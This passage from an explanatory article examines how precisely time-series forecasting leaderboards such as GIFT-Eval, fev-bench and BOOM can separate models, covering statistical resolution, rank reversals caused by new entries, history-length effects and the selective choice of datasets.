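| Statistical ensemble | 47.7% | 16.4% |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0% |

The statistical ensemble is the combination that came sixth in M4. It is well behind the foundation models here, although it failed to run on four tasks and received the naive forecast's score for them. N-BEATS was not in the comparison.

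TiRex has a higher win rate than TimesFM 2.5 but a lower skill score. To see whether such differences are reliable, Shchur and colleagues drew 1,000 new sets of 100 tasks from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores, this time for quantile forecasts. Chronos-2 stayed clearly ahead, but either TiRex or TimesFM 2.5 could have been second.

### The resolution of GIFT-Eval

Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated how small a difference each of several leaderboards can detect. They define resolution as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level detects with 80% power, meaning in 80% of repeated samples. The formula is

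resolution = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × standard error

The two t values are points on Student's t distribution. For the entries in fourth and fifth place on GIFT-Eval, they are 2.11 and 0.86, and the standard error is 2.24 rank places. The test detects a difference only if the observed gap is more than 2.11 × 2.24 = 4.7 places. If the true gap were exactly 4.7 places, the observed gap would exceed that threshold half the time. Raising the true gap by 0.86 standard errors increases the chance to 80%. The multiplier is therefore 2.11 + 0.86, or about 3.0, and the resolution for this pair is 6.7 places.

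The standard error depends on what counts as an independent observation. Four of GIFT-Eval's datasets supply eight configurations each. A model that forecasts solar power well at one horizon will probably do so at another, so Sikder and Pillutla treated the 28 datasets as the independent units, not the 97 configurations. They found these values for neighbours in the top ten on 7 September:

| Places | Gap | Standard error | Resolution |
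|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.25 | 3.05 | 9.31 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.44 | 3.30 | 10.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.94 | 0.99 | 2.94 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 6.67 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.07 | 2.29 | 6.80 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 4.21 |
| 7 and 8 | 1.42 | 2.62 | 7.86 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.65 | 3.35 | 10.20 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.74 |

The median resolution is 6.8 places and the median gap is 0.91 places. The top ten spans 11.0 places, less than twice the resolution.

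Every gap between neighbouring places is smaller than the resolution for that pair. The gap between ninth and tenth place is still significant on its own (p = 0.036), because a test sometimes detects a difference below the resolution. But nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, and no neighbouring pair differs significantly after a correction for multiple tests.

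The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of datasets. To separate fourth place from fifth, it would have to fall from 2.24 to about 0.33, which would take about 48 times as many datasets, or 1,342 instead of 28. That is probably an underestimate, because results vary more from one source to another among the fev-bench datasets that do not overlap with GIFT-Eval. This greater variation would raise the number by a further 60%.

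Ranks do not show how much methods differ in accuracy. Measured by the geometric mean of the errors, adjacent methods in the top ten differ by about 0.5%, while the smallest detectable difference is about 5%. A test with 28 such datasets could therefore easily miss a lead of 3%, the size of N-BEATS's lead over Smyl in OWA. M4 can detect much smaller differences, but only for its own mix of business and economic series.

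The calculation appears sound. When Sikder and Pillutla resampled the real datasets so that no true difference remained, their test wrongly found one 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Resampling GIFT-Eval's configurations as if they were independent gave false alarms in 10% to 35% of cases. fev-bench's published intervals are also computed as if its tasks were independent, so they may be too narrow, although few of its tasks reuse a dataset.

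### Five other leaderboards

Sikder and Pillutla ran the same analysis on five more leaderboards. The third column divides the resolution by the median gap between neighbours, so a value below 1 means that the data can usually tell neighbours apart:

| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Resolution / median gap | Neighbouring pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
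| fev-bench | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| fev-bench-mini (20 tasks) | 15 | 7.0 | 1 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |

Only BOOM, a collection of measurements from computer systems, can separate its top ten models. This result assumes that its 2,554 series are independent, which is doubtful because one fault can affect many measurements at once. When the researchers grouped the series into 23 domains, the ratio rose to 2.04 and only five of the nine pairs differed significantly. BOOM also covers only monitoring data, so a retailer cannot use its ranking to choose a model for umbrella sales.

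Developers often report differences close to these limits. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) says that a general model for tables of data came sixth of 29 on fev-bench, 1.1 points above a related model built for time series. At skill scores of around 45%, 1.1 points is a difference in error of about 2%, and the smallest difference fev-bench can typically detect is about 3%. Because the two models are related, they may make similar errors, which would make a small difference between them easier to detect.

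### Places that change because of other entries

On a leaderboard that averages ranks, a new entry can reverse the order of two older ones. Suppose methods A and B forecast umbrella sales for five shops, and method C arrives later. These are their errors:

| Method | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Shop 3 | Shop 4 | Shop 5 | Average rank before C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
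| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 14 | | 2.6 |

C is worse than B at every shop, but it beats A at two of them, where A drops to third place. B therefore overtakes A, although neither method's forecasts have changed.

Sikder and Pillutla replayed the histories of four leaderboards and counted how often this happened in the top ten. They found 43 reversed pairs (20 on GIFT-Eval, 13 on TIME, 8 on Chronos Benchmark II and 2 on fev-bench) in 31 of 226 updates. TIME's official order uses a geometric mean, so its 13 reversals occurred only in a separate column of average ranks. In one GIFT-Eval update, three new entries reversed the order of three existing ones, whose average ranks had been 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85.

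Such small changes can affect what developers advertise. Racine.ai says its system *RacineCast-1*, a fixed blend of four public models, came first when added to the GIFT-Eval board of 7 July 2026. Two months later, a version the company calls stronger ranked tenth.

A developer could also try to manipulate average ranks by submitting near-duplicates of existing models. When the researchers added an almost exact copy of one GIFT-Eval entry, the order of the top ten changed in 42 of 128 cases.

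### The history a model receives

Resolution covers only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of datasets. A model's score also depends on how many past values it receives, and the leaderboards do not record this. Sikder and Pillutla ran four models on the 70 GIFT-Eval configurations with long enough series, once with the documented history length and once with at most 512 values:

| Model | Change in error with the shorter history | 95% interval |
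|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | +15.3% | +4.1% to +32.6% |
| Toto 1.0 | +15.3% | +4.0% to +27.1% |
| Moirai 2.0 | +6.2% | +1.6% to +10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | +2.7% | −0.9% to +6.2% |

The two largest increases are bigger than the 11.8% difference between the best and worst entries in the top ten, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. Adding datasets would not reveal the problem, because the same setting affects a model's results on all of them. A limit of 512 would make almost no difference for M4's yearly series, which mostly have fewer than 30 training values.

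The best history length also differs between tasks. In *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, Abdelmalak, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) found that failing to tune it for each task can reverse rankings, particularly between models that forecast each series separately and models that use several series together.

### Choosing the datasets

When a comparison uses few datasets, the choice of datasets can decide which model wins. There are 1,001 ways to choose four datasets from fourteen, which helps explain how Roque and colleagues could make 46% of their models look best by carefully choosing four.

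*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a deliberately absurd example from time series classification, where a program sorts series into categories. The supposed improvement was to delete the first quarter of every series. This beat the standard method on all 20 datasets the researchers chose to report, but not across the whole archive.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, examined the long-horizon benchmarks on which most new neural networks compete. They retested five models, most of which their developers had reported as winning the majority of comparisons. They tuned each model separately for each dataset and trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets. These are the average squared errors of four of the models. The fifth, TimeMixer, failed badly on one dataset, which distorts its average:

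| Test | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Without the dataset MotorImagery | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Six datasets, without the 96-step horizon | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| Six datasets, without 192 steps | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 |
| Six datasets, without 336 steps | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
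| Six datasets, without 720 steps | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

Most of iTransformer's large lead comes from one dataset. On the six datasets in the lower rows, the winner depends on which horizon the researchers leave out. DLinear's win is less informative than it looks, because the averages imply that it did much worse at 336 steps than at 720, which is unusual and may reflect one very poor result.

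Developers make similar choices in their own papers. Brigato and colleagues point out that the iTransformer paper combined four similar datasets into one average, which raised the share of comparisons its model won from 33% to 71%. Papers on recent long-horizon models also tend to leave out N-BEATS. In one widely used comparison of tuned models, N-BEATS came second with a squared error of 0.313, between PatchTST (0.305) and iTransformer (0.317).

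To show how easily a new model can look like a winner, the team built one called iPatch. It had the best average rank of six models, at 3.07, while the others ranged from 3.43 to 3.71. A test of all six found no significant differences (p = 0.95). But with only 14 datasets, the Nemenyi formula requires two models to differ by about 2.0 rank places before the difference counts as significant. The data are therefore not enough to identify a winner, though the models may still differ in quality.

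The team did report that iPatch was significantly better than iTransformer, because it won on 11 of the 14 datasets. This is weak evidence, since an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.057 and this was one of 15 pairwise comparisons. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks and again finds that small changes to the set-up strongly affect the conclusions.

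### Remedies and what they cost

Sikder and Pillutla recommend that leaderboards publish their resolution and show tiers, groups of entries that the data cannot separate from the leader. This would discourage users from choosing a model because of a meaningless gap. All ten leading GIFT-Eval entries select or combine several forecasters for each series, much as the best M4 entries combined methods. Nine of the ten declare no code for reproducing their results. A company might do better with a single public model whose results are about as good.

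However, the tier depends on the scoring rule. GIFT-Eval's leading tier has three entries when they are scored by average rank, but 17, including the public model TimesFM-3, when they are scored by the geometric mean of their errors. Entries in the same tier also may not be equally good, since one with very variable results can be included because its average is uncertain.

Another remedy is a score that does not depend on the other entrants, such as OWA or the geometric mean, so that unrelated submissions cannot reverse the order of two older entries. But a geometric mean gives more influence to datasets on which errors differ widely. With this score, one dataset accounted for more than half of the uncertainty in 28 of the 45 pairs in GIFT-Eval's top ten, compared with three pairs under average ranks. The researchers' usual test then gave false alarms about 16% of the time. They replaced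 it with one that counts each dataset once and ranks the differences by size. The new test worked well but does not assess the leaderboard's own average. They suggest publishing the largest share of the uncertainty that comes from any one dataset.

Recording the history length and other settings would take little effort, because the evaluation software could collect some of them automatically. These records would make results easier to reproduce but would not make the ranking more precise.

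To detect smaller differences, leaderboards need more independent data. This remedy takes the most work, because someone has to find, clean and maintain every added dataset. GIFT-Eval would need 1,342 datasets, and even fev-bench has only 96. More horizons or frequencies from the same sources add little. More entries make the problem worse by crowding the top of the table. GIFT-Eval gained 42 entries between 7 September and 13 November, and the ratio of its resolution to the median gap rose from 7.5 to 36.
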